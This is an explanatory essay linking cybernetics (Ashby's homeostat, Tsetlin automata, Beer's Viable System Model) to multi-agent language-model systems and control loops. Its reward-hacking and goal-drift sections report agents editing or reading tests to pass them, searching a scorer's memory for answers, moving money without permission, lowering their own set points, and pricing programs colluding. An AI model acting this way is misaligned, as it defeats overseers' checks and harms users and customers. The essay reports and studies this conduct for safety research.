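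new estimate of member i = sum over all members j of (weight i gives to j × estimate of j)

Suppose three agents estimate how long a database move will take, and the true answer is 12 hours. Agent A says 20, B says 12 and C says 8. A gives half the weight to its own estimate and a quarter to each of the others. B and C each give half to their own estimate and half to A's, perhaps because A writes more confidently.

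| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 15 | 15.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 15.25 | 14.75 |

The group settles on 15, a weighted average of the starting estimates in which A's counts for half and B's and C's for a quarter each. DeGroot's model leads to agreement as long as every member can influence every other, directly or through others, and at least one member gives some weight to its own view. The two agents that endlessly swap miles and kilometres do not meet the second condition, because each copies the other completely.

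B began with the right answer and gave it up. The equation could not have prevented this, because it does not include the true figure. If the move really took 30 hours, the agents would still agree on 15. The exchange resembles negative feedback because every round reduces a deviation, but that deviation is the distance between the agents' answers. A thermostat would have the same fault if it compared its reading with those of other thermostats instead of with the room.

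Language-model agents can behave this way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one forecasting case in which criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view, and another in which a team looking for consensus settled near the midpoint of its members' estimates. These single cases show that the problem occurs, but not how often.

### Debate against voting

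In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether debate improves answers. Five copies of the same small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, including tests of arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. In the simplest method, the group took the most common of the five answers. In the others, the agents first read one another's answers and revised their own for several rounds. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for two models.

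| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate among all, then a vote | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds of debate among all, then a vote | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Two rounds through a central agent | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting beat debate with much less computing, since it needs five answers and two rounds of debate need fifteen. On medical questions, however, the Qwen agents did slightly better after a debate than with voting. With a larger version of Qwen, voting and the best debates scored about the same on the two benchmarks that Choi and colleagues tried.

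Choi's central agent did poorly, while Kim and colleagues' orchestrated teams did comparatively well, but the central agents in the two studies had different jobs. Kim's orchestrators divided up work that involved searching and using tools, so the workers brought back new information. Choi's central agent only combined answers to a question that every agent had already seen, which added no outside information.

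Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model of belief. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the tally. It then adds the answers it sees, its own included, to the tally. Suppose each agent starts with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. If it sees four right answers and one wrong one, its tally becomes 7 to 3 and its belief in the right answer rises to 70 per cent. If it sees two right and three wrong, the tally becomes 5 to 5 and its belief falls to 50 per cent. On average it will see three right answers out of five, which gives 6 to 4, or 60 per cent again. In general:

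expected new belief = (S × own belief + n × average belief of those it hears) ÷ (S + n)

S is the total of the agent's tally and n is the number of answers it sees. If the average belief of the agents it hears from equals its own, its expected belief stays the same. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but doesn't tend in either direction. An agent surrounded by better-informed colleagues would improve, but if they all listened to one another, the colleagues would on average lose what the agent gained.

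Voting helps in this model. Five independent agents that are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 68 per cent of the time. If they read one another's answers before voting, each is still right 60 per cent of the time on average, but the majority is right only about 67 per cent of the time. The agents are now more likely to be right or wrong together, and a vote works best when mistakes are independent.

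The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. An agent that could recognise a sound proof would give it more weight than three confident guesses, and debate would then tend towards the truth. Choi and colleagues found that their agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, so these small models apparently did not judge reasons to any useful extent, though a stronger model might.

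They also tried adding the missing signal. In one version, any agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose from about 71 per cent to 83, well above a plain vote. This version needs the answer key, so it only works on questions whose answers are already known. In two practical versions, agents leaned towards the previous round's majority, a signal from inside the group that they had already used. With two rounds of debate, these versions reached 76.3 per cent, which repaired most of the harm but did not beat a plain vote.

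Messages exchanged between agents without an outside error signal are therefore not corrective feedback in the cybernetic sense. A program's tests provide such a signal because they pass or fail regardless of what the agents believe. Team theory shows that messages can also help when agents have seen different evidence, as in the finance task, where agents read different documents. Choi's agents all had the same question and no other information.

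### Diverse and identical agents

Designers often give agents different roles or models to try to cover more situations. Ashby's law of requisite variety offers some support for this if the situations call for different responses, but a team that gives one final answer does not benefit from a correct suggestion that it discards.

Choi and colleagues compared teams of identical agents with teams whose agents had different personas, all running on the same Qwen model. On school mathematics, a diverse team that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist got 93.7 per cent of answers right by voting, against 94.0 per cent for identical agents. On medical questions, a team with personas such as a doctor and a psychologist got 82.4 per cent right by voting, against 79.4 per cent for identical agents, and 84.2 per cent after two rounds of debate, against 80.5 per cent. The gain in medicine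 may be real, but it is small, and the personas may have helped by focusing the model on medicine rather than by making the agents different from one another. A comparison with five copies of the doctor would have helped to test this.

Kim and colleagues mixed models instead of personas in 13 teams doing web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model. Mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher, which they attributed mostly to the stronger member. In one exception, among Anthropic's models, a team with a weak orchestrator and strong workers solved 42 per cent of cases, while a team of only strong models solved 32 per cent. In all three companies' model families, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator.

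This is a poor test of variety, because mixing a strong model with a weak one changes the team's ability as well as its diversity, and the weak model may add no new responses. Kim and colleagues also found that teams whose agents produced very similar outputs were slightly less successful, but the correlation of −0.136 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in success between runs.

None of these experiments counted the disturbances in a task or the distinct responses available to a team, so none of them confirms or refutes Ashby's law. They are evidence against the looser belief that more varied teams are generally better. A proper test would compare mixed and unmixed teams on the same budget, using two models of equal ability that fail on different cases and a reliable way of choosing between their answers.

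### One agent for each control loop

Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, took a standard structure from control theory, used for industrial processes, and put a language-model agent in charge of each feedback loop. Each agent is given its own variable, set point and place in the order of priority. Fixed selectors resolve conflicts between agents.

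A selector is a simple rule that picks the highest or lowest of several values. Suppose one agent in a barn requests a fan speed of 30 per cent to control the temperature, and another requests 55 per cent to control the humidity. A MAX selector chooses 55. If a third agent, which protects the animals from cold, allows no more than 45, a MIN selector placed after the first one reduces the speed to 45. The agents do not negotiate, and they cannot change the result by arguing for their own settings.

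Nogueira and Skogestad tested the design on the ventilation of a dairy barn over a four-day scenario with weather from different seasons. The agents ran on a small Qwen model on one graphics card. Each agent made 1,152 decisions, one every five minutes, and wrote a reason for each, which an operator can inspect. One version used a fixed program as the orchestrator, and another used a Claude model that acted more slowly.

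This design draws explicitly on control engineering. Its safety comes from the structure, which Nogueira and Skogestad say settles every conflict in the same way whatever the language model produces. The old selectors would do this equally well with ordinary controllers in the loops. The agents contribute the written explanation and perhaps some flexibility. In their summary of the study, Nogueira and Skogestad do not claim that the agents ventilated the barn better than conventional controllers would have.

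Telukunta and colleagues group this design with several others that apply control theory to single agents, and object that none of them accounts for what happens when controlled agents interact. That is too harsh on selectors, which handle one important interaction, conflicting commands to the same fan. But selectors do not deal with effects that travel through the process, such as when one agent's heating dries the air and causes a second agent to respond.

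*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way for chemical plants that develop a fault. Agents propose a recovery plan, a simulation tests it, and fixed rules check it against the plant's limits. If no plan passes in time, a conventional safety system takes over.

### The distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) gives clearer evidence of what an agent adds, although it tests one agent supervising conventional controllers and not a team. Rosenthal used a well-known model to simulate a distillation column that separates a mixture into two products. Every five minutes the agent could change the purity targets, and a conventional controller then adjusted the flows to meet them. The controller used model predictive control, which calculated the adjustments from a simplified,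 linear description of the column. Rosenthal ran the controller with and without the agent at 16 operating conditions and added up the errors.

When the column started far from its targets, adding the agent cut the accumulated error at the 95th percentile from 162.1, with the conventional controller alone, to 58.6. But when the column started on target and the incoming mixture changed, which is a basic job for a regulator, adding the agent raised the error about tenfold, from 0.38 to 3.9.

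In the main failure that Rosenthal traced, the agent changed its own set point. The prompt told the agent to minimise the accumulated error but did not make clear which target the error referred to. In some runs, when a disturbance pushed the purity down, the agent lowered the target to match. Similarly, a thermostat could eliminate its error in a cold room by lowering its setting from 20 °C to 17 °C, but the room would stay cold. Wang and colleagues' proposal to let an outer loop revise the acceptable region carries the same risk.

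At one operating condition, this happened in six runs out of ten. After Rosenthal added one line to the prompt, it happened in none, and the typical error fell from 6.4 to 0.13. So the failure came from an unclear instruction, not from an inability to regulate. But in all ten corrected runs, the agent left the operator's targets alone for the whole hour, which was the best response to these disturbances. Rosenthal tried the correction at only three operating conditions with one kind of disturbance, so it is uncertain how much of the tenfold gap the added line would close elsewhere.

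Another test, at the column's normal operating condition, helps to distinguish the agent's contribution from the controller's. It also included the simpler PID controllers. The table shows the accumulated error, using the median of ten runs where an agent was involved.

| Change in the incoming mixture | PID alone | PID with agent | Predictive control alone | Predictive control with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
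| Flow up 20% | 0.331 | 1.020 | 0.013 | 0.133 |
| Flow down 20% | 0.304 | 0.549 | 0.021 | 0.198 |
| Composition up 10% | 0.018 | 0.139 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Composition down 10% | 0.018 | 0.147 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

Replacing PID with predictive control reduced the error in every row, with or without an agent. Adding the agent increased the error in seven of eight comparisons. These runs used the original prompt, and a clearer one might have prevented much of this increase, but the improvements in the table came almost entirely from predictive control, an old method.

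Rosenthal also tested a safety gate, a fixed program that copies the state of the column and simulates the next 30 minutes under the agent's proposal. If the simulation breaks any of nine limits, the gate keeps the last target it accepted. In the condition where the agent had followed the drift, the gate cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77, but it did not bring the column back to its original target. Each early step of the drift stayed within the limits in the 30-minute simulation, so the gate had already accepted a lowered target before it first rejected a proposal.

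The gate's upper safety limit was the same as the required purity, 99 per cent, so the controller's slightest overshoot counted as a violation. Such overshoots caused 534 of the gate's 590 interventions. At one operating condition the gate rejected even the correct target, and all 50 runs ended at the first step. A homeostatic range needs some space between a regulator's target and its limit.

The agent's success at reaching distant targets is the best evidence in these studies that a language model can add something to a control structure. Rosenthal suggests that the agent helped because it could choose intermediate targets, while the controller's linear description is inaccurate far from the conditions it was made for. The size of the gain is uncertain because about half of the agent's runs in this part of the test failed to finish, and those that finished may have been the easier ones.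 With a second model, only 33 of 800 runs finished. The agent was also compared with a controller whose settings stayed fixed, and a short program that moved the target in small steps might have achieved the same gain without a language model.

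## Experiments on learning agents in feedback loops and with homeostatic goals

The agent that supervised Rosenthal's distillation column could lower its own target, which a thermostat cannot do. An agent that learns can change more of the feedback loop, including how it responds and the conditions its partners face. Cyberneticians built and analysed simple learning machines from the 1940s on, but those machines worked under particular conditions that today's learning agents may not meet.

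### The homeostat

Ashby completed the homeostat in March 1948 at Barnwood House, the psychiatric hospital in Gloucester where he worked. Alan Turing had suggested that he simulate the machine on a computer, but Ashby built it from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units. Each unit carried a pivoted magnet, and the machine had to keep all four magnets near the centre. As Ashby explains in *Design for a Brain*, each unit sent the others a current proportional to its magnet's deflection, and the currents it received pushed its own magnet. When someone pushed a magnet aside, the connections between the units determined whether it came back to the centre or the magnets swung further and further out.

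When a magnet passed about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a stepping switch moved to the next of its 25 positions. Each position gave the unit's connections different strengths and directions, which Ashby had taken from a published table of random numbers. Four switches gave the machine 25⁴, or 390,625, settings. The machine kept changing settings until the magnets returned within that limit. A timer allowed a change only every two or three seconds, which left time to test each setting.

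In a test with a single unit, an operator reversed a connection, and the first new setting happened to be stable. After another reversal, the machine went through three unstable settings before it reached a stable one. Ashby also joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat became unstable and reached a new setting. When the operator removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new setting was stable only with the fibre in place.

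Ashby acknowledged the machine's weaknesses. If it adapted to one environment and then to another, it had to start from nothing when it returned to the first. It could find one setting that suited two alternating environments, but this kind of search soon takes too long as the number of environments grows. Suppose each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and the machine needs a second on average to find a setting for one. Ashby calculated that it would need about a minute and a half to find a setting that suited three environments, and 3.2 billion centuries for twenty.

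His best-known calculation is for a system of 1,000 parts, each with a probability of one half of becoming stable in any second. The average time until the whole system is stable depends on whether parts stay stable once they become stable.

| How the parts become stable | Average wait |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 in the same second | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
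| All trying at once, each keeping its success | About 11 seconds |

The last figure is so low because about half of the remaining parts succeed each second, leaving 500, then 250, then 125, and about one after ten seconds. Ashby's book gives 8 minutes for the second-to-last case and half a second for the last. He seems to have multiplied by one half where his formulas divide by it. His formula for the last case also gives the wait for a typical part, but the slowest of a thousand takes longer. His conclusion still holds after these corrections because the gap between the first row and the others remains astronomical.

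The same reasoning supports the common practice of having coding agents save each change that passes its tests. But Ashby assumed that the parts were completely separate, so none could undo another's success. If each stable part instead had a 1 per cent chance per second of being upset by its neighbours, about 980 of the 1,000 parts would be stable at any time, but all 1,000 would be stable together for only about 2.5 seconds in every billion. A team whose agents often break one another's finished work is therefore much closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

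### Tsetlin's automata and the Gur game

The homeostat searched at random and had no memory of what had worked. In the early 1960s the Soviet mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin studied machines that were almost as simple but kept a little memory of past rewards. A Tsetlin automaton chooses between two answers and has a row of states for each. A reward moves it one state deeper into its present answer. A penalty moves it one state back towards the border between the rows, and a penalty at the border makes it change its answer. An automaton with five states per answer therefore needs several penalties before it abandons an answer that has often been rewarded.

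Tsetlin used these automata to study coordination in what is now called the Gur game. A round goes as follows:

1. Each player answers yes or no without seeing the others' answers.
2. A referee counts the yes answers.
3. The referee looks up the probability of reward for that count. The probability is highest at the count the referee wants.
4. The referee draws separately for each player, rewarding it with that probability and penalising it otherwise, whatever the player answered.
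5. Each player changes its state by the rule above.

The players send no messages and do not know how many others are playing. Nobody tells them what the referee wants. Even so, if their memories are deep enough, the group spends most of its time at or near the right count.

A game with two players is small enough to work out exactly. Suppose two agents should take different tasks, and each answers yes for one task or no for the other. The referee rewards each player with a probability of 0.9 when their answers differ and 0.3 when they match. Players who guessed at random would divide the tasks correctly half the time. Automata with one state per answer divide them correctly in 70 per cent of rounds, and automata with two states per answer in about 97 per cent. However, more memory also makes the automata slower to adapt. If the referee began to reward identical answers instead, automata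 with many states per answer would need a run of penalties before any of them switched.

Brian Tung and Leonard Kleinrock brought the Gur game into computer networking in the 1990s, and in 2003 Ranjit Iyer and Kleinrock proposed using it to keep the right number of sensors in a network switched on. Ole-Christoffer Granmo's Tsetlin machine, introduced in 2018, recognises patterns with teams of Tsetlin's automata. Developers of language-model teams have mostly used other methods, since their agents can exchange messages about who is doing what.

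### Partners that learn at the same time

The two-player game also shows how non-stationarity hurts performance. If one player never changes its answer, the other player faces fixed odds, with one answer earning a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other answer 30 per cent. If both players learn, those probabilities swap whenever the partner switches answers, even though the referee's rules stay the same. The table gives percentages of rounds.

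| States per answer | Correct split, partner fixed | Correct split, both learning | Rounds in which the partner switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5 | 70.0 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 2.3 |

Having a partner that learns lowers performance by 17.5 percentage points with one state per answer, but by only 1.4 points with two. The drop is smaller mainly because each player switches much less often, which gives its partner a steadier environment. Slow learners are better partners for each other, at least while the task stays the same.

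Di Paolo notes that whether we can say an ultrastable system has learned depends on how much its two loops differ in timescale. When several agents learn at once, the way a partner responds can change as fast as its individual actions, so the timescales no longer differ. An agent then cannot tell whether a bad result came from an ordinary disturbance or from a change in how its partner responds.

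Researchers can measure how much a neural-network agent has adjusted to one partner by pairing it with another. Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained pairs of agents several times with the same method but different random starting points, then paired agents from different runs. In a game of laser tag, the average reward fell by 34 per cent on a small map and 72 per cent on a larger one. In some other games it hardly fell, so the size of the drop depends on how much the task makes the agents rely on each other. The test measures the dependence that results from learning together, but not how fast the agents' rules changed during training.

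Agents that learn together can settle into stable behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two reinforcement-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. No theorem guaranteed that the programs would settle, but they did in almost every session, typically after hundreds of thousands of rounds, and at prices well above the competitive level. When the experimenters made one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both prices drifted back up. The pair was stable in Ashby's sense, but customers would have paid more as a result. Each program's feedback measured only its own profit, so nothing in either loop pushed prices back towards the competitive level.

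### Raising the signal without doing the task

A feedback loop reduces the error its sensor measures. If the sensor measures something slightly different from what people want, a simple regulator will be slightly wrong, but a learning agent may find that exploiting the difference is an easier way to score well. Wiener anticipated this problem in 1960, when he warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Stuart Russell quotes the warning in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on controlling AI. On this point, cybernetics has a documented influence on current AI safety research.

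Language models can produce the effect within a single job, without further training, as Alexander Pan and colleagues showed in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one experiment, an agent repeatedly rewrote social media posts to attract more engagement. Engagement rose, but the posts also became more toxic. In another, an agent trying to pay a bill got an error because the account held too little money. It resolved the error by moving money from elsewhere without permission. The models in these experiments are now old, but the mechanism does not depend on a particular model.

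Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini later measured this behaviour with *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of programming tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the written requirements. An agent could pass only by breaking the requirements, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. On one version of the software-repair tasks, GPT-5 passed, and therefore cheated, 76 per cent of the time. Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating to almost nothing, but agents that cannot see their tests also lose useful feedback on honest work.

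METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found a similar pattern in 2025 with OpenAI's o3 model. The model gamed the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1 per cent at a larger and more varied set. METR suggested that the difference arose partly because agents could read the scoring program in the first set. One trick was to search the running program's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and return it. Both experiments show that the rate of gaming depends heavily on how much access the agent has to its sensor. The percentages themselves are weak evidence about present models, because both experiments used models from 2025.

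A feedback loop can also go wrong when nobody tries to cheat. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that tried to improve an agent's instructions by altering them, having a language model judge the agent's work, and keeping the changes that scored well. One test case was mislabeled, so when the agent correctly reported that tax clauses were missing, the judge counted the report as a false alarm. The program then removed the rules on tax compliance from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at the task.

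A small example shows how one wrong label can mislead the search. Suppose only one of 20 test cases concerns tax, and its label is wrong. Sound instructions score 19 and instructions without the tax rules score 20, so the search will choose the worse instructions every time. If three of the other cases also concern tax and have correct labels, the instructions without the tax rules score only 17 and lose. A person who read the scores once would have seen one wrong number, but the search, as the paper points out, repeatedly used that number to decide how to change the instructions. Separately, a program misread the judge's reply and gave instructions with most of their content removed a score high enough to beat every correctly scored set.

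Ashby's account of the thermostat implies part of the remedy in these cases, which is to check that the whole loop moves the system toward its goal. But a designer has to check a thermostat's wiring only once, whereas a search that tries thousands of changes also tests the sensor, and will tend to find any case where the sensor's reading differs from the real result.

### Homeostatic goals

Most reinforcement learning asks an agent to collect as much reward as possible. A homeostatic goal asks it to keep some quantity near a target, so that too much is as bad as too little. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin gave a way to combine the two in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability* (2014). In its simplest form, their rule is:

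reward = previous distance from the target − new distance from the target

The animal's reward is the reduction in its distance from its target. Moving from 3 units below the target to 1 unit below earns 2 points, and then overshooting to 2 units above loses 1. An agent that earned a point for every meal could eat forever, but under this rule it gains nothing by making itself hungry in order to eat. Moving 2 units away loses 2 points now, and moving back earns 2 points later, which are worth only 1.8 if the next step's reward counts for nine-tenths as much as the present one.

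Roland Pihlakas, an independent AI safety researcher, argues for homeostatic goals in *Why Modelling Multi-Objective Homeostasis Is Essential for AI Alignment* (2025). An agent with such a goal has no reason to push any quantity to an extreme, and it can stop once everything is within range. Having several homeostatic goals also discourages it from sacrificing one for another. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between answering customers and repairing software, and each job needs five. If it earns a point for every hour worked, spending all ten hours on customers earns as many points as an even split. If it instead loses points equal to the square of each surplus or shortfall, the even split loses none and spending all ten hours on customers loses 50.

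Pihlakas and colleagues tested whether language models follow such a goal in *BioBlue* (2025), a set of simple simulations in which a model reads the current quantities as text and chooses its next action. The tasks were to harvest a renewable resource without using it up, to keep one quantity near its target, to keep two quantities near their targets, and to balance two goals that have no upper limit but bring diminishing returns. They used two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

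The models often did well at first, and in some runs they stayed successful to the end. In others they abruptly began to keep increasing a quantity despite its target, or to pursue one goal and neglect the other, and they seldom recovered. The problem was worst in tasks with more than one goal. Pihlakas and colleagues conclude that these models understand bounded goals but tend towards unbounded, single-minded ones, and that short tests would have missed this.

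The failures are real, but their cause is less certain. A model that has just written "consume 5" twenty times may write it again because it is continuing the pattern, which would look like runaway consumption even if the model had no tendency to maximise. To separate the two explanations, one could give a model a long record of moderate choices and then change the situation so that the right amount is suddenly large. A model that continues patterns would keep choosing moderate amounts, while one that tends to maximise would choose more. Nobody outside the original group appears to have published a replication, so it is unclear how far the result extends to larger and newer models.

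Pihlakas had earlier worked with Joel Pyykkö on *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024), a related set of tests for agents that move on a grid. Some of the tests include other agents that need the same food, which makes these tests closer to a coordination problem. An agent that stops eating when it has had enough leaves more for the others, so bounded goals could reduce conflict in a team even without a rule for sharing.

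### Goal drift

In the homeostatic tests, the model's behaviour departs from its goal even though the goal stays the same. Researchers call this goal drift when the agent has a longer, more open-ended task. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline when it faces competing goals, or after it has pursued another goal as a means to an end. The baseline is needed because an agent may perform badly for reasons other than drift.

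The agents traded shares in a simulated market. In some runs, an agent was told at the start to put one aim first, such as low emissions, and then received messages urging it to put profit first. In other runs, it had to earn money for a time before returning to its original aim. An agent could drift from its goal by making the wrong trades or by failing to sell investments that no longer served that goal.

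All the agents drifted to some degree, and more so over long runs and under pressure, but some drifted much more than others. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra support from its harness, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues looked for a cause by changing one part of the setup at a time. They found evidence that agents become more likely to continue patterns in their own record as it grows, which would also fit the sudden failures in BioBlue.

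The finding counts against treating goal drift as a simple failure of homeostasis. Restating the goal, as Wang and colleagues recommend, would work well if intermediate results and error messages had crowded it out. But if the agent is copying its own earlier choices, the goal may be present and still have little effect. Shortening or clearing the record might then help more. An experiment could compare the two remedies on the same runs.

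*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tests newer models using the code from the earlier market simulation. It reports that these models mostly kept to their goals when they worked from the start, even under pressure, but many drifted when they had to continue the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. This complicates team theory's advice about handoffs, because an agent that receives another agent's whole conversation may also pick up its habits. A handoff that included the facts but left out the record of choices might keep most of the benefit, though a summary also loses some information.

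Over very long runs, agents can fail in worse ways than drift. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had agents manage a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Some models made a good profit on average, but every model had runs where it went badly off course, for example by misreading a delivery date and never recovering. These failures did not coincide with the context window filling up, which suggests that forgetting was not the main cause. The agents received daily figures on sales and cash, so the runs also show that an accurate sensor is of little use to an agent that has stopped responding to it. Wang and colleagues use the term "feedback blindness" for cases where an agent repeats an earlier plan without taking account of the result.

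### Who chooses the variables

With homeostatic goals, the difficulty of specifying what people want becomes one of deciding which quantities count and where their limits lie. Ashby notes that if the limits are badly placed, an ultrastable system may pursue the wrong goal, or fail to act while an essential variable is close to a fatal value. Animals, for example, spit out strychnine because it tastes bitter, but they have no defence against a tasteless poison. He also describes a seven-year-old girl who was born unable to feel pain, so she could not sense when her body was near its limits. She had broken an arm without complaint, and her mother several times found her leaning against a hot stove.

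*Gubernaut* (2026) gives a present example. It describes a fixed program that regulates the simulated emotions of a language-model agent, keeping a variable called arousal within bounds. The first version took account of how intense a message was but not whether it was friendly or hostile. When a user apologised with feeling, the controller read the apology as further pressure, and the agent failed to calm down. The designers added the missing variable and changed the rule to:

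pressure = intensity × max(0, −valence)

Valence is positive for friendly messages and negative for hostile ones. An insult with an intensity of 0.9 and a valence of −0.8 now produces a pressure of 0.72, while an equally intense apology with a valence above zero produces none. The revised controller passed a scenario that the designers had held back for testing. They had written down the correction and the standard for passing before the test, and they didn't change the controller's gains or thresholds, so the improvement very probably came from the new variable. People discovered that valence was missing by looking at a failure, and no amount of adjustment within the first version would have revealed it.

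Another objection applies even when the designers have chosen well. A bounded goal limits the outcome an agent pursues, but not how much it does to make that outcome more certain. Nick Bostrom illustrates this in *Superintelligence* (2014) with an agent that has to produce a fixed number of paperclips and keeps checking its count forever. Similarly, suppose an agent must keep a room at 20 °C, and its power supply has a 1 per cent chance of failing. A second, independent supply reduces the risk of losing power to 0.01 per cent and a third to 0.0001 per cent, so each new supply brings the agent slightly closer to certainty.

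Designers usually address this by penalising the agent for effort. If the penalty for each extra supply equals that for a 0.1 per cent risk of failure, the second supply is worth adding and the third is not. This solves the problem in this example, but the designer must set the size of the penalty and know in advance which kinds of effort to penalise. Bounded goals are therefore a partial improvement on maximising. They remove the reward for extremes but do not help determine whether the chosen variables are the right ones.

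### What the homeostat could not reach

The old machines worked partly because the part that adapted could not change some other parts of the feedback loop. The homeostat could change its connections, but not the 45-degree limit or the relay that detected it. The operator who reversed its wires did not study its settings first. In the Gur game, the referee counted correctly and did not change the desired number to suit the players.

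An agent built on a language model often has no such barriers. Its set point may be a few lines of text in a record that the agent fills with its own words, and in the market simulation those words could outweigh the instructions. The designer therefore has to keep the set point fixed, for instance by storing the goal and limits where the agent can read but not change them.

The assumption of an accurate sensor fails in a different way. A sensor can be accurate for years in ordinary use and still mislead a learner, because the learner produces unusual results that the designer never tried. Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach helps prevent tampering, as *ImpossibleBench* found, but it would not have corrected the bad tax label. To correct that, someone has to compare a sample of high-scoring work with what the task required.

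The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the regulated system does not adapt to its regulator. Training agents one at a time, with the others held fixed, keeps the rules each agent faces steady for a while, and slower learning had a similar effect in the two-player game. Neither method helps when agents are learning what their reviewer overlooks. If the reviewer changes its checks in response, it becomes another learner in the loop.

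## Reports from systems that were run

Organisations have used cybernetic designs and large teams of agents for real work, and some have published accounts of what happened. These accounts can prove that a system is feasible or that a particular failure can occur, but they cannot establish what caused the outcome. If a company reorganises its agents, changes the model and rewrites the prompts in the same month, nobody can tell which change raised the output. Published cases are also a biased sample, because few companies describe projects they abandoned.

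### The Viable System Model

Beer set out his Viable System Model in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and revised it over the next decade. By "viable" he meant able to survive independently in a changing environment. He argued that every viable system performs the same five functions, which he called Systems 1 to 5. The table shows these functions in the team of agents from the first section, which moves a company's booking software to a new database.

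| System | Function | In the booking project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the work | Agents that convert records and rewrite queries |
| 2 | Stops the working units from disturbing one another | A shared list of field names and a rule about who edits which file |
| 3 | Manages the present and divides up resources | An orchestrator that sets budgets and deadlines |
| 4 | Watches the outside world and prepares for change | An agent that reads the database supplier's announcements |
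| 5 | Sets the purpose and limits | The owners, who decide that no booking may be lost |

Systems 3 and 4 often have conflicting priorities, and System 5 decides between them. For example, if the supplier plans to withdraw a feature next month, System 4 has a reason to redesign the project, while System 3 has a deadline on Friday.

System 3 gets most of its information about the work from the units' own reports, which leave things out and may be too favourable. Beer therefore gave it an audit channel, often written 3*, for occasional direct inspections of the work. Suppose an agent reports that it has converted every record, but 5 per cent of them are damaged. An auditor who opens 20 records at random has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one damaged record, and one who opens 60 has a 95 per cent chance, whereas a second summary from the same agent would add no information.

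Beer also allowed for urgent signals that skip the usual levels, which he called algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. If an agent starts deleting live bookings, the owners should hear about it at once rather than in the orchestrator's weekly summary.

Each unit that does the work in a large organisation is itself a viable system with its own five functions, and so are the units inside it. Beer meant this repetition to deal with requisite variety, since each level handles most of its own disturbances. If every level settled nine-tenths of the problems that reached it, 1,000 problems at the bottom would leave 100 for the next level and 10 for the one above.

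The model is hard to test because a determined observer can find all five functions in almost any organisation that has survived. A fair test would require defining in advance what counts as, say, System 4, and then checking whether organisations without it fail more often.

### Project Cybersyn

In Chile, Beer had the chance to apply his model to a national economy. Salvador Allende became president in November 1970 and brought many large firms into state ownership. Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development corporation, knew Beer's work and wrote to him in July 1971 asking for help managing the firms. Eden Medina, a historian of technology, describes what happened in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) and in a later book. Beer and a Chilean team designed models of the factories and built a network to carry economic data quickly. The project, Cybersyn, had four parts.

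| Part | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Connect firms to Santiago by telex, a network of machines that send typed messages | In use from 1972 |
| Cyberstride | Check the firms' figures for signs of trouble | Ran on data from some firms |
| CHECO | Simulate the Chilean economy to try out policies | Remained experimental |
| Operations room | Show the state of industry to a small group of decision-makers | Reached the prototype stage |

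Firms were to send a few figures regularly, such as output, stocks of raw materials and absences. Suppose absences at a cement works rose from 4 per cent to 12. Cyberstride would estimate whether the rise was temporary or the start of a lasting change. If it looked lasting, the works' own managers would get an alert. The level above would get one only if those managers had not solved the problem within an agreed time. The delay in this algedonic signal was meant to let people close to the problem deal with it first.

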